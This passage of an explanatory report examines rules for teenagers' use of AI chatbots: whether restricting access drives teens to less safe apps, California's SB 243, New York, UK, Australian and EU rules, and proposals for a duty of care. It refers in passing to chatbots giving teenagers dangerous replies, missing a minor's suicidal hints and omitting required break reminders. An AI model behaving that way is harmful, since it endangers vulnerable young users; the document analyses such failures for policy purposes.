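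Restricting access may also lead teenagers to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, raises this concern and cites the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual roleplay. That popularity shows that such apps attract teenagers, but not that restrictions elsewhere drove them there.

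How much movement would cancel the benefit of a ban depends on how bad the alternatives are. Take the invented failure rates used earlier, 1% of conversations in ChatGPT's teenage mode and 5% in the adult version. If OpenAI closed the teenage mode and a share *q* of its users moved to the adult version, or to an app that was no safer, the failure rate per original conversation would change from 1% to

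*q × 5%*

if they chatted as often as before. The ban would reduce the number of bad conversations only if fewer than one in five moved. If the alternative failed in 20% of conversations, the limit would be one in twenty. This counts only bad replies, so it leaves out the time a ban might give back to teenagers as well as the help it would take away.

Requiring proof of adulthood, as the Institute recommends, would make it much harder for teenagers to move to the adult version. It would also mean checking the ages of hundreds of millions of adults, and teenagers could still use other apps. A legal rule that applies to every provider would make switching apps less of a problem, at least for providers within the regulator's reach.

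### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, goes beyond refusals. An operator may not run a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also

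- disclose that the user is talking to an AI,
- remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions that the minor engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

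The law's duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, so they may not protect a 14-year-old registered as an adult. Which products the law covers is also debatable. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes a companion, built around a lasting character and relationship, from an assistant, built for tasks. But the statute's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, which ChatGPT arguably can.

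If the law does cover ChatGPT, the missing break reminders don't prove a violation. The test sessions lasted about three hours, which is when the first reminder is due, and it is unclear whether "continuing" use includes a series of separate chats.

SB 243 does not require operators to show that their protocols work. They must report the number of crisis referrals each year, but not the number of users who needed one. An operator whose chatbot made 740 referrals in 1,000 serious cases would report the same figure as one whose chatbot made 740 in 10,000. The closest the law comes to a quality standard is requiring operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

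California has since gone further on advertising with a new law that, according to the Institute, will require companies to turn off settings such as ad personalisation for Californian teenagers, who shouldn't be able to turn them back on even by unlinking from a parent. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to regularly remind users of every age that they aren't talking to a human. Many other states are considering rules. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by August 2026.

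Outside the United States, the duties depend more on the type of service or content:

- **Australia.** Industry codes that have applied to AI companions since March 2026 require providers to keep under-18s away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, with age checks where the risk calls for them.
- **United Kingdom.** The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users share with one another, as on Character.AI, and those that search the web. Where a user-to-user service allows pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from it. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.
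- **European Union.** The AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI. A European Parliament resolution of November 2025 called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but it isn't binding.

The British standard for age checks comes closest to requiring a safeguard that works, because the regulator expects the method to be accurate, robust and reliable. But the standard covers only how a service establishes a user's age, so a service could meet it and still miss a 15-year-old's hints that she wants to die.

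No U.S. federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children or guard against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The GUARD Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. It would not require companies to prove that the chatbots teenagers could still use are safe.

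Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes a legal duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products for such harm and publish the results. The published results would give outsiders some of the evidence they now lack, such as how often alerts arrive. The duty would not outlaw every failure, because a company can take reasonable care and still run a chatbot that sometimes gives a teenager a dangerous reply.
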